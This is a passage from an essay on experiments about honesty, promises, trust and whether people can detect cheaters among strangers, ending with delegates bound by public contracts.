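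## Experiments on honesty, promises and reciprocity between strangers

The evolutionary models show when a conscience could survive, but not whether people have one. Economists test for one by having strangers play these games once for real money, without knowing who their partner is. A player who cares only about money should cheat. If she doesn't, she either misunderstood the game or wants something besides money.

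In the simplest design, each participant makes a single choice. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used this design with 348 people at a Californian university. Participants earned $7 for defecting against a cooperator (T), $2 if both defected (P) and $1 for cooperating with a defector (S). The reward for mutual cooperation (R) varied from session to session.

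| R | Extra gain from cheating a cooperator | Share who cooperated | Average cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 23% | $1.69 |
| $4 | $3 | 34% | $1.68 |
| $5 | $2 | 51% | $1.51 |
| $6 | $1 | 60% | $1.00 |

The last column shows how much more a cooperator would have earned on average by defecting, given how many of the others cooperated. Many people cooperated anyway, and more did so when defecting would have gained them less.

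Differences in how strongly people feel guilt would produce this pattern. Suppose cheating a cooperator would make someone feel as bad as losing $3.50. When R is $3, she always defects, because cheating gains her $4. When R is $4, she cooperates only if she expects at least two-thirds of the others to cooperate, and when R is $6, two-sevenths is enough. Participants who cooperated did expect more cooperation from others than defectors did, which fits conditional cooperation, though people may also assume that others resemble them.

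Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, because participants with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. But ordinary altruism, or habits carried over from repeated dealings, would also produce more cooperation as R rises.

### Trust and resentment in the pooled results

Most experiments on trust follow a design that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. A trustor and a trustee each start with $10. The trustor sends any part of hers, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors in that analysis sent 50 per cent of their money on average, and trustees returned 37 per cent of what they could, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues,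 2024).

A trustor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum. At the average rates, she sends $5, the trustee receives $15, and he returns $5.55 that he could have kept, so she gains 55 cents. People are therefore much more trustworthy than selfish players would be, but only just enough to make trusting them worthwhile.

These averages depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the game. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier draft by Johnson and Mislin based on 84 replications, cites one study in which trustors sent 31 per cent and another in which they sent 76 per cent. Differences in procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in trust and 30 per cent of the variation in trustworthiness. In the later, larger analysis, the share returned depended on how much the experimenter multiplied the money, whether people played both roles, and whether they were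 students.

Kovacs and colleagues ran the trust game online with 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Trustors sent 60 per cent and trustees returned 34 per cent. The 34 per cent isn't strictly comparable with Johnson and Mislin's 37 per cent, because it is a share of everything the trustee could return, including his own starting money.

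Some trustees may return money out of general generosity rather than reciprocity. Researchers measure that generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say. In Christoph Engel's 2011 pooled analysis of dictator games, 64 per cent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28 per cent of the sum. Kovacs and colleagues had every participant play this game too. What people gave as dictators explained about 10 per cent of the variation in what they returned as trustees, more than any other factor. Reciprocity, which the researchers inferred from how far people matched others' contributions to a joint project, also helped explain what trustees returned, particularly when the trustor had sent little.

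Whether a trustee repays out of generosity or a sense of obligation hardly matters to the trustor, who is equally safe with either. The distinction matters more for the theory, because a generous person would also give money to people who had never trusted him, and those gifts bring him no trust in return.

Confusion about the rules can hardly explain gifts in the dictator game, where players need to understand only who gets how much. The game therefore helps answer Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West, who argued in 2013 that what looks like cooperation in some laboratory games is confusion. Colin Camerer also criticised their methods.

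The ultimatum game tests for resentment. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. The offers alone are weak evidence of fairness, because a selfish proposer who feared a refusal would also offer a good share. Dictators, whose offers cannot be refused, give only 28 per cent, which suggests that fear of refusal accounts for part of the difference. The refusals are better evidence, because a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to leave a stranger with nothing.

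Resentment, like guilt, has less effect on behavior when more money is at stake. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refused less often when there was more money to divide. Proposers reacted only slightly to the stakes. The predicted offer fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum in the data and the largest, which was more than a sixth of a country's annual income per head. The refusal rate also varied across regions of the world, while offers did not differ significantly. This is slightly at odds with the commitment theory, which suggests that proposers should offer less where responders refuse less often. But each study supplied only average offers, which are a crude measure of such an adjustment.

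### Why people keep promises

A promise in a one-shot interaction has no force unless the person who made it would mind breaking it. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) propose that people mind because they would be letting down someone who was counting on them, and they test this with a game. A trustor decides whether to enter a partnership. If she stays out, she and the trustee get $5 each. If she enters, he can take $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can roll a die. Rolling always gives him $10, and it gives her $12 unless the die shows a one, which leaves her with nothing. A trustor who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether he took the $14 or rolled a one.

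If the trustee rolls, the trustor gets $10 on average. If he thinks she puts the chance of his rolling at t, he believes she expects 10t dollars, so not rolling lets her down by that amount. If g measures his sensitivity to guilt, rolling is worth 10 to him and not rolling is worth 14 − 10gt, so he rolls if gt is more than 0.4. A trustee with g = 0.5 rolls only if he thinks the trustor is more than 80 per cent sure he will. If g is below 0.4, he never rolls, however much he thinks she trusts him.

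Here the trustee's guilt depends on what he thinks the trustor expects, whereas in the evolutionary trust game it was a fixed amount. A promise can therefore make him more trustworthy by raising her expectations, and her decision to go in may also do so, even without a promise. If she cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, she will go in only if she thinks he is more likely than not to roll. A trustee who works this out will roll if his g is above 0.8.

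Charness and Dufwenberg ran 15 sessions of 24 to 36 people each. In some sessions, the trustee could write the trustor a message in his own words before they played. Afterwards, participants guessed what the others had done or expected, and earned $5 for a good guess. Trustees who thought trustors expected more of them were more likely to cooperate. When the trustee had promised to cooperate, both trustors and trustees cooperated more than twice as often.

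Participants may have been trying to look good to the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind replication designed to remove this influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

A more serious problem is that the promise and the expectation always occurred together. A trustee who keeps promises because he dislikes breaking his word will also think, correctly, that the trustor expects him to keep this one. His belief would accompany his honesty without causing it. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) found a way to separate the promise from the expectation.

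His 192 participants, students in Jena, chatted in pairs by computer, and most of them promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of each pair as the dictator, who could take €14 and leave the other with nothing, or roll the die on the same terms as before. In half the pairs, the computer first gave the dictator a new partner. The dictator knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat with someone else, but the new partner didn't know she had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected just as much from a dictator who had never spoken to her as from the one who had made the promise, and the dictator could see that.

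| What a dictator who had promised to roll now faced | Share who rolled | How strongly he thought she expected it (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The partner he had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new partner with someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new partner with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

In the first two rows, dictators rolled far more often for a partner to whom they had personally made a promise. The two shares would be about the same if people kept promises only to avoid disappointing expectations. The last two rows also count against that explanation, because another person's promise raised what the dictator thought his partner expected but hardly changed what he did.

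There is little evidence that dictators rolled because they had come to like the people they had chatted with. Those who had chatted without promising anything rolled for the same partner only 52 per cent of the time. However, there were just 75 such cases, and people who avoid making promises may differ from others in other ways.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, responded by replacing the free-form messages with a single ready-made promise that the trustee could send or not send. If people dislike breaking their word as such, a ready-made promise should bind them too. But it had hardly more effect than no message, and Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that their evidence mainly supports guilt aversion.

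The two findings are easier to reconcile than the two theories. In Vanberg's experiment, expectations without a personal promise had little effect, and in *Broken Promises*, the form of a promise without any personal words also had little effect. People seem to feel bound by promises they make to their partner in their own words. Even so, about a quarter of Vanberg's dictators broke such a promise for €4. Roughly half rolled when they owed their partner no promise, so much of the decency in these games doesn't depend on promises.

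### Being honest and seeming honest

In 2013 Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published an experiment on lying in which people rolled a die in private, so that nobody could catch a liar, and reported the result. They earned as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing.

Researchers can estimate how many people lied from the reports as a group, though they can't prove that any one person did. If 600 people roll a fair die, about 100 of them should get each number. Suppose a six pays nothing and only 40 people report one. Nobody gains by inventing a six, so about 60 of the 100 people who rolled one must have lied, while 40 told the truth and earned nothing. The reports in the actual experiment also fitted a mixture of honest people and liars.

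*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combines 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Some liars report a four when a five would earn them more. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) discusses the leading explanation, that people dislike being suspected of lying. A five is the obvious lie, so a person who reports a four gives up a franc but attracts less suspicion. Abeler and colleagues concluded that explaining the data requires both this concern for one's image and a dislike of lying itself.

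One of their experiments tested this by varying how often the better-paid result came up in a game with only two results. If half of all participants actually get the good result and one in five of the rest claims it falsely, 83 per cent of those who report it are telling the truth. If only one in ten actually gets it and the rest lie at the same rate, the figure falls to 36 per cent, and every such report looks suspicious. People with the bad result lied less when the good one was rarer, although they could not be caught in either case.

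Fries distinguishes two things that people who care about seeming honest might want. They may want others to believe that they told the truth on this occasion, or to think them the sort of person who hates lying. When lying becomes more common, claims become less credible, which should discourage someone who fears suspicion from lying. But if many decent people lie, being a liar reflects less badly on one's character, so someone who cares about how others see his character may lie more readily. The pooled data are consistent with both motives.

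A trustor has reason to worry about someone who only wants to seem honest, because he will behave well when an observer could draw conclusions from his actions and cheat when none could. This makes him close to a mimic. *Honest Lies* tried to measure how many people are like that. Participants first predicted the results of die rolls, earning more for accuracy, and later reported the results themselves. A selfish participant would confidently predict one result and then report it, whatever the die showed. Participants did cheat in their reports, but they lost money by making predictions that looked innocent. Once they had established an honest appearance, they cheated as much as they could. In all, 95 per cent were willing to pay something to appear honest, while only 44 per cent showed a preference for honesty itself.

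That 44 per cent doesn't measure how many people are trustworthy in general. Lying in a die-roll game takes money only from the experimenter, and nobody has relied on the participant's word, whereas Vanberg's dictators had made a promise to a particular person who would lose if they broke it. The larger figure still suggests a reason for caution about laboratory honesty, since participants who feel that someone might be judging them may behave well for that reason alone.

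### Lost wallets and a television jackpot

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues tested the honesty of people outside the laboratory who didn't know they were being studied. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of hotels, banks, museums and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each was a transparent case with business cards that gave the owner's email address. Some contained no money, and others held the local equivalent of about $13.

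"Civic Honesty Around the Globe" reports an experiment in which researchers handed employees wallets they claimed to have found. Employees contacted the owner of 51 per cent of the wallets with money and 40 per cent of those without, although a selfish employee would have more reason to keep a wallet with money in it. In the USA, the UK and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing about $94, and employees contacted the owner of 72 per cent of these. The researchers think that keeping a wallet with money feels more like theft than ignoring one without, and that people will forgo money to avoid seeing themselves as thieves.

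Critics objected to using emails as the only measure of honesty. Yang and colleagues tested this objection in China by also checking whether they could recover the wallets (*Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement*, 2023). Employees there sent emails about as rarely as in the original study, but many more of the wallets were recoverable because people had kept them safe without writing to the owner. A country's low score may therefore reflect its email habits as much as its honesty. Comparing wallets with and without money within one country is less exposed to this problem, since both groups of employees shared the same habits.

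The wallet experiment was close to a one-shot interaction, but not quite one, because the person who handed in the wallet had seen the employee's face, colleagues might have been watching, and the owner could have come in to ask about it.

A British television show, *Golden Balls*, offered much larger sums. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing therefore earned a contestant twice as much as splitting if the other split, and nothing either way if the other stole. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied these choices in *Split or Steal?* (2012). The average jackpot was more than $20,000, but a few very large ones raised the average, and most contestants played for far less. At the average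 jackpot, a contestant who split with another splitter gave up more than $10,000. Overall, 53 per cent of contestants chose to split.

Contestants split more often when the jackpot was small by the standards of the show, even if it would have been a lot of money elsewhere. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" effect. It suggests that how much money it takes to make people act dishonestly depends on what they compare the sum with, which would make it harder for others to predict when someone will follow their conscience. They were also surprised to find little sign of conditional cooperation, since contestants weren't more likely to split with someone who could be expected to split.

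Before choosing, the contestants talked, and nearly all of them tried to sound cooperative. *Malleable Lies* (2019), by Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, classifies their statements and finds that contestants who said outright that they would split were more likely to do so than those who hedged or only implied it. Someone who says "I want us both to go home with something" and then steals can tell himself afterwards that he never lied. People who plan to cheat apparently prefer such wording, which fits Vanberg's finding that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. A partner can also use the wording as a clue to whether the other contestant will split.

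The show is better evidence about the effect of large stakes than about anonymity. Contestants knew that their families, employers and a large audience would see them steal, so they had reputations to protect, but 47 per cent still stole.

### A mistake worth making

All these results are consistent with the view that nobody evolved to be honest in one-shot interactions. People may cooperate with strangers because natural selection prepared them for repeated dealings and they can never be sure that any given one is the last. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated this idea in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*.

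Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations. In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff and the partner gains more. Some pairs played once and others for many rounds. An agent didn't know which kind of pair it was in, and saw only a clue that was right more often than not. It could either defect in every round or play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Agents that earned more left more offspring.

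Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3, half of the pairs play only once, and the rest play ten rounds. In one of the main examples, an agent who concludes from the clue that she is in a single encounter is wrong 16 per cent of the time. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, she can err by defecting when the encounter is repeated or by cooperating when it is not.

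- If she cooperates and the encounter is single, she earns 2 instead of 3 and has lost 1.
- If she defects and the encounter is repeated, she earns 3 once and then nothing, when ten rounds of cooperation would have brought her 20. She has lost 17.

Her expected loss is 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 if she cooperates and 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 if she defects, so she does better to cooperate even though she believes, correctly, that she will probably never see this partner again. With five rounds, the expected loss from defecting is 1.12, which is still more than 0.84.

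Agents in the first generation of the simulation defected whenever they judged an encounter to be one-shot. Their descendants evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the encounters they judged to be one-shot when repeated interactions averaged five rounds, and in 96 per cent when they averaged ten. When the cue was more reliable, so that these judgements were wrong only 7 per cent of the time, agents still cooperated in 47 per cent of such encounters if repeated interactions averaged ten rounds.

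In a second set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to form a belief. They became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-shot. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of the truly one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of the repeated ones. Delton and colleagues got similar results with a much less forgiving strategy, under which a player who has suffered one defection never cooperates again, and these results held when agents sometimes defected by accident.

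The argument gives a strong reason to doubt that cooperation in a single encounter must be a sign of altruism or group selection. It explains why cooperation should rise with the benefits at stake, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiment of Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini. It also doesn't depend on people being able to read each other's character.

The simulation's weak point is that it allows only two strategies, cooperating from the start or never cooperating. In 2017, Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen examined what happens when agents can also defect at first and start cooperating once they see that the interaction continues. In the ten-round example, an agent who defects in the first round and then always cooperates earns 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second while her partner retaliates, and earns 2 in each of the remaining eight. Her total is 18, only 2 less than if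 she had cooperated from the start. Mistaking a repeated interaction for a single one therefore loses her 2 instead of 17. Weighted by its 16 per cent chance, that loss averages 0.32, so this mistake is now less harmful than cooperating in single encounters, which loses her 0.84 on average.

This escape works only if her partner is forgiving. If her partner never forgives a first defection, the mistake again loses her 17, and the original argument holds. So the dispute depends partly on how readily people give a second chance to someone who began by cheating them.

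Jagau and van Veelen also question how often important interactions were repeated. Two neighbours may meet every day for years, yet only once or twice in a lifetime will one of them be able to save the other from ruin or betray him. If people can tell such situations from everyday favours, the situations are close to one-shot interactions even among acquaintances, and a habit of reciprocity in them would have had little chance to evolve.

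Pedro Dal Bó (2005), and later Dal Bó with Guillaume Fréchette (2018), found that participants cooperate more in games that will probably continue than in games that will probably end. People who respond to that difference can probably also understand that an anonymous laboratory game happens only once. This evidence counts mainly against the second version of the simulation, in which agents become bad at recognising single encounters, rather than the first, in which they recognise them perfectly well and cooperate anyway. Under the first version, cooperation should fall as repetition becomes less likely, without disappearing, and that is roughly how people behave.

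### Why anonymous games cannot settle where a conscience came from

Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have built sincere generosity into people's motives, so that they feel it even where they see nothing to gain. They disagree with Frank about why this feeling spread. On their account, it kept people from losing valuable friendships through a hasty mistake, whereas Frank holds that it made people acceptable as partners. Either process could have produced a person who returns $5.55 to a stranger, as could assortative matching.

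Vanberg's result isolates a preference for keeping one's word, but it doesn't settle the matter either. This preference might have helped our ancestors win trust, or it might equally have kept them from betraying someone who would remember the promise when they next met.

Anonymity makes these experiments convincing by ruling out reputation, as the trustor can't see whom she is dealing with. But in Frank's theory, a conscience benefits its owner only if others can detect it, at least imperfectly. An honest trustee in the laboratory gives up money, yet the trustor would have sent him the same amount if he had been dishonest. To find out whether honesty could have made him better off as a commitment device, experimenters have to let strangers meet before they play, and then see whether they can tell who will cheat them.

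## Experiments on whether people can tell who will cooperate

Frank's argument assumes that people can predict better than chance who will cheat them. He tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put 99 students into groups of three strangers, and each group talked for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two members of their group, so anyone who meant to cheat had a reason to seem honest. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding.

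Each student then chose in private whether to cooperate or defect, for payoffs of $3 (T), $2 (R), $1 (P) and nothing (S), and predicted what each of the other two would do. Nobody learned what a partner had chosen. Predictions of cooperation were correct 81 per cent of the time, and predictions of defection were correct 57 per cent of the time.

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Total |
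|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 | 161 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Total | 146 | 52 | 198 |

### Why raw accuracy misleads

The students predicted 151 of 198 choices correctly, or 76 per cent. They would have done almost as well by predicting cooperation every time, since 74 per cent of the choices were to cooperate.

Someone who always predicted cooperation would never have identified a defector. A fairer comparison is with someone who predicts cooperation as often as the students did, 81 per cent of the time, but picks the people at random. Since 74 per cent of people cooperated, random picking would be right about 0.81 × 0.74 + 0.19 × 0.26 = 65 per cent of the time. The students were right 11 percentage points more often. Their advantage was largest when they predicted defection, where random picking would have been right only 26 per cent of the time.

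Researchers often use an odds ratio instead, because it does not depend on how many people cooperate. In this experiment, the odds that a guesser predicted cooperation were 130 to 16, or about 8.1, when the partner was a cooperator, and 31 to 21, or about 1.5, when the partner was a defector. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the guesses were unrelated to whether the partner cooperated.

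In the table, partners expected cooperation from 89 per cent of the people who cooperated, but also from most of those who defected (60 per cent).

### Later attempts to repeat the result

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three further experiments of the same kind and reanalysed data from a German experiment that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002. They adjusted their estimates because each person made several guesses, which are not independent of one another.

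| Experiment | People | Predictions | Talk beforehand | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in twos or threes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
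| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |

The first experiment failed, and Sparks and colleagues designed the second to follow the original more closely. The third gave the best result, but its participants found out afterwards what their partners had chosen, so the game was not strictly one-shot.

Combining these four experiments with the original and with one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues gives an odds ratio of 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Leaving out the third experiment lowers it to 1.99. People do better than chance, but by much less than the 1993 figures suggest. At an odds ratio of 2.19, guessers who expect cooperation from 80 per cent of cooperators will also expect it from 65 per cent of defectors. The results differ between experiments by more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular kind of meeting well.

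These figures leave out people who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have made the guessers seem more accurate.

Frank's envelope example was about old friends. Friends may be easier to read than strangers, but they also know better how to fool each other. There is little evidence on whether people predict their friends' choices more accurately. Some of Brosig's participants already knew each other, and their predictions were all correct. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, people who knew each other were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Both groups were very small.

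### Small talk

In all these experiments, people knew about the game while they were talking. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) studied conversations between people who didn't know about it. They invited 105 students to a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers" and had them chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two members of their group. Each player could keep $3 or pass it to the other player, in which case it doubled. After choosing, the students guessed the others' choices and earned $1 for each correct guess.

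The students cooperated 66 per cent of the time. They correctly guessed how the others had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. They would have earned more by always guessing cooperation, which would have been right 136 times.

Participants mostly assumed that others would treat them as they had treated others. In 87 per cent of cases, the guess matched the guesser's own choice. Manson and colleagues asked for the guesses after the choices, which may have encouraged this, since people who have just cheated a stranger feel better if they believe the stranger cheated them too. Once the guesser's own choice was taken into account, participants expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on callousness and manipulation. This result was not robust, but it may mean that charm misled them. Collins worried that people would make this kind of mistake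 about psychopaths.

People who know about the game before they talk can promise to cooperate, and the listener has to judge whether the promise is a lie. The wording of the promise can be a clue, as it was on *Golden Balls*. Small talk gives the listener no promise to judge, and the speaker may not yet have an intention to reveal. That could explain why the two kinds of experiment had different results, though the conversations also differed in length (ten minutes versus thirty).

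Frank's theory is partly compatible with this result. Merchants and lenders know what they are negotiating, so the announced game is closer to their situation. But if people can detect only an intention about a particular deal, they have no way to pick out an honest partner before a deal is proposed.

Masako Kikuchi and colleagues reported in 1997 that only generally trusting people could predict choices in an unannounced game after a discussion of a neutral topic. In 2012 David DeSteno and colleagues, including Frank, found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices in an unannounced game better than strangers who had chatted over the web.

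People may correctly predict whether a partner will cooperate by using facts about the partner, without detecting involuntary signs of guilt or other feelings. In half an hour, they find out what their partners study and where they grew up. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, investigated whether learning the self-interest model makes people behave more selfishly. If it does, knowing what a partner studies could help people predict better than chance. In the small-talk experiment, students from wealthier neighbourhoods cooperated more, and everyone cooperated more with attractive partners.

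### Clips and faces

Video lets researchers separate watching a person from talking to one. Manson and colleagues showed films of the conversations in their study to two new groups of students. One group, of 70 people, watched without knowing that they would be asked about a game afterward. They were right 228 times out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance. The other group, of 35 people who knew what to look for, did no better than chance. They were right 213 times out of 411, compared with 207 expected.

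The better result came entirely from viewers who watched people of the opposite sex. Nobody had predicted this, and it rests on 29 viewers, so it may well be a fluke. If it isn't, it suggests that an onlooker can be a better judge than someone busy making a good impression. The two viewers of each film agreed no more than expected by chance, so viewers weren't all picking up on the same obvious sign.

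Longer clips don't seem to help. Karolina Sylwester and colleagues found in 2012 that viewers did better than chance after watching players for one to five seconds, but not after one or two minutes. Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues reported in 2010 that 20 seconds of film were enough to recognise a lasting altruistic disposition. The researchers filmed people in a setting unrelated to the game, so the result is better evidence about character than about a passing intention. But the people on film had no reason to disguise themselves, and Frank's argument requires signs that remain visible even when people try to hide them.

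Photographs are the hardest case for the theory, because a still face has no voice, breathing or timing and so shows hardly any of the signs on Frank's list. Michael Stirrat and David Perrett argued in 2010 that the width of a man's face is related to his trustworthiness, but Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt found in 2013 that looking at men's faces did not lead to accurate predictions. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people in a trust game could judge trustworthiness from a face to some extent, but became less accurate when they had more information. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) had students make trust decisions and predictions for money from photographs, and found that neither was related to how trustworthy the people in the photographs had been.

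The dispute is partly about how to edit the photographs. Some researchers remove the hair, clothes and colour to isolate the face, but this also makes the task unlike judging people in ordinary life. Jaeger and colleagues tried both cropped and uncropped photographs and got the same result with both. If faces do carry usable information about honesty, there is too little for careful experimenters to find reliably. In any case, a fixed feature such as a wide face would not support Frank's account of guilt, which requires a sign that guilt itself produces.

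### Four gestures and a robot

DeSteno and colleagues tried to find out which signs people use to judge whether a stranger will cooperate. They filmed strangers talking in pairs and counted various gestures. Each person then played a game with their partner in which they could give away up to four tokens that were worth more to the partner. No single gesture predicted how many tokens someone would give, but four did in combination. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces gave fewer tokens.

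People who fidget may also differ in many other ways, and a human actor told to cross his arms might unintentionally give other cues. DeSteno and colleagues therefore used a humanoid robot whose movements they could control exactly. An operator had it make the four gestures in some conversations and different gestures in others. Participants expected the robot to give them fewer tokens when it had made the four gestures.

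The robot had no feelings to betray and no plan to cheat, so people were responding to its movements alone. Someone who controls the movements can therefore control the impression. This is a difficulty for Frank's theory, in which a sign deserves trust because the feeling produces it. However, all four gestures are signs of a cheat, so a mimic only needs to suppress them while he thinks about something else. The robot experiment doesn't test whether people can do that, and if they can't, the result doesn't refute Frank's theory. A machine, or anyone whose body someone else has programmed, can do it without effort.

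It is also doubtful that the four gestures predict defection. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's instructions to count them in their own films. People who defected against both partners made the gestures slightly more often than people who cooperated with both, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The guessers did not base their guesses on the gestures.

The experiments differed in ways that could matter. People talked in pairs in one and in threes in the other, where crossed arms might be aimed at either of two people. A choice between keeping and giving everything is also a cruder measure than a choice of how many tokens to give. But DeSteno and colleagues chose their four gestures from a list of twelve after seeing which ones fitted the results. There are 495 ways to pick four gestures from twelve, and some of them will fit any set of results quite well. The robot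 experiment confirmed that people mistrust the gestures, but it could not confirm that the gestures reveal who will actually cheat.

### Whether people are accurate enough

Gauthier's condition is harder to meet than beating chance. It compares p, the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, with q, the chance that an egoist fools one of them. To apply it, we can assume that the cooperators in the 1993 experiment were constrained maximisers and the defectors were egoists. This infers character from a single choice, which is not unreasonable, since over 90 per cent of the students in the small-talk experiment treated both partners alike. We can also assume that a constrained maximiser cooperates with exactly those people she predicts will cooperate.

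Then q is 60 per cent. Two constrained maximisers cooperate only if each trusts the other, so p is 0.89 × 0.89, or 79 per cent, if their judgements are independent. The ratio p/q is 1.3. For constrained maximisers to earn more than egoists with the payoffs in that experiment, the ratio would have to be more than 2 even if almost everyone were constrained, and more than 2.4 if 74 per cent were. With 74 per cent constrained, a constrained maximiser would earn $1.43 on average and an egoist $1.88. If judgements always coincided, because a conversation that goes well convinces both people, the ratio would rise to only 1.5.

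These are the most favourable figures available. At the pooled odds ratio of 2.19, p/q can't get much above 1, however strict or lenient people are about whom they trust. Raising p/q to 2 would require an odds ratio of nearly 7.

In Frank's own model, unlike in the experiments, people can choose their partners, but honesty survives only if its signs are even clearer. With payoffs in the same proportions, honesty could not survive when 80% of honest people and 30% of dishonest people looked trustworthy, an odds ratio of 9.3.

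Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reached a similar conclusion in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) by comparing what people earned. The title refers to a thought experiment in biology about altruists who recognise each other by a green beard. Fehr and Fischbacher accept that people who have met and made promises can predict each other's choices better than chance. But selfish participants still earned more than conditional cooperators, so evolution would favour the selfish ones.

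One explanation for the correct predictions is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating when you expect your partner to cooperate. Suppose a woman has spent ten minutes convincing her partner that she will cooperate. If he is a conditional cooperator, he will cooperate too, and she can predict this from how the conversation went. She can predict it just as well if she plans to cheat him, so skill at prediction gives honest people no particular advantage.

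Frank (2005) replied in the same journal issue. He restated his rule that economists may assume people have tastes beyond self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes don't hinder people in getting resources. By that rule, comparing earnings is the right test, and the results in these games count against his view.

But the prisoner's dilemma may be too hard a test. In the evolutionary trust game, only the trustee's honesty is in doubt. Being trusted raises an honest trustee's earnings from 0.4 to 0.8, and those of a trustee who cheats without guilt from 0.4 to 1, so honest trustees do better if people trust them more than 1.5 times as often as they trust cheats. The 1993 rates of 89 and 60 per cent fall just short of that ratio.

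Honest trustees could earn slightly more than cheats if trustors were pickier. If trustors trusted only half of the honest trustees, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that they trusted 31 per cent of the cheats. Honest trustees would then earn 0.60 on average and cheats 0.59. Trustors would have reason to be this picky only while between 39 and 58 per cent of trustees were honest. So the accuracy people show after a short conversation could just about support a mixture of honest people and cheats in dealings of this kind, assuming that people judge trustees as well as they judge partners in a prisoner's dilemma and that cheats don't get better at hiding.

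## Programs and contracts that prove a machine's commitment

After half an hour of talk, people predict a stranger's choice a little better than chance, which is barely enough to make honesty advantageous. They have to guess the rule the other person follows. A contract or computer program puts that rule in writing, so the other side can read it before deciding what to do. Two strangers can then have grounds for trusting each other even if both are selfish. The examples below use a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

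### Delegates with public contracts

In 1991 Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied games in which players delegate their decisions. Ao and Wu (2026) summarise the result in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. Contracts with the delegates that everyone can see serve as commitments, and they can support cooperation that the players could not have reached by playing the game themselves.

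Suppose each delegate tries to get as many units as he can, but his contract makes him forfeit 3 if he defects against a delegate whose contract contains the same clause. Defecting against such a delegate would leave him with 5 − 3 = 2, so he cooperates and gets 3. He defects against anyone else, because the clause doesn't apply. An employer who leaves the clause out therefore gets at most 1, while one who includes it gets 3 if the other employer does too.

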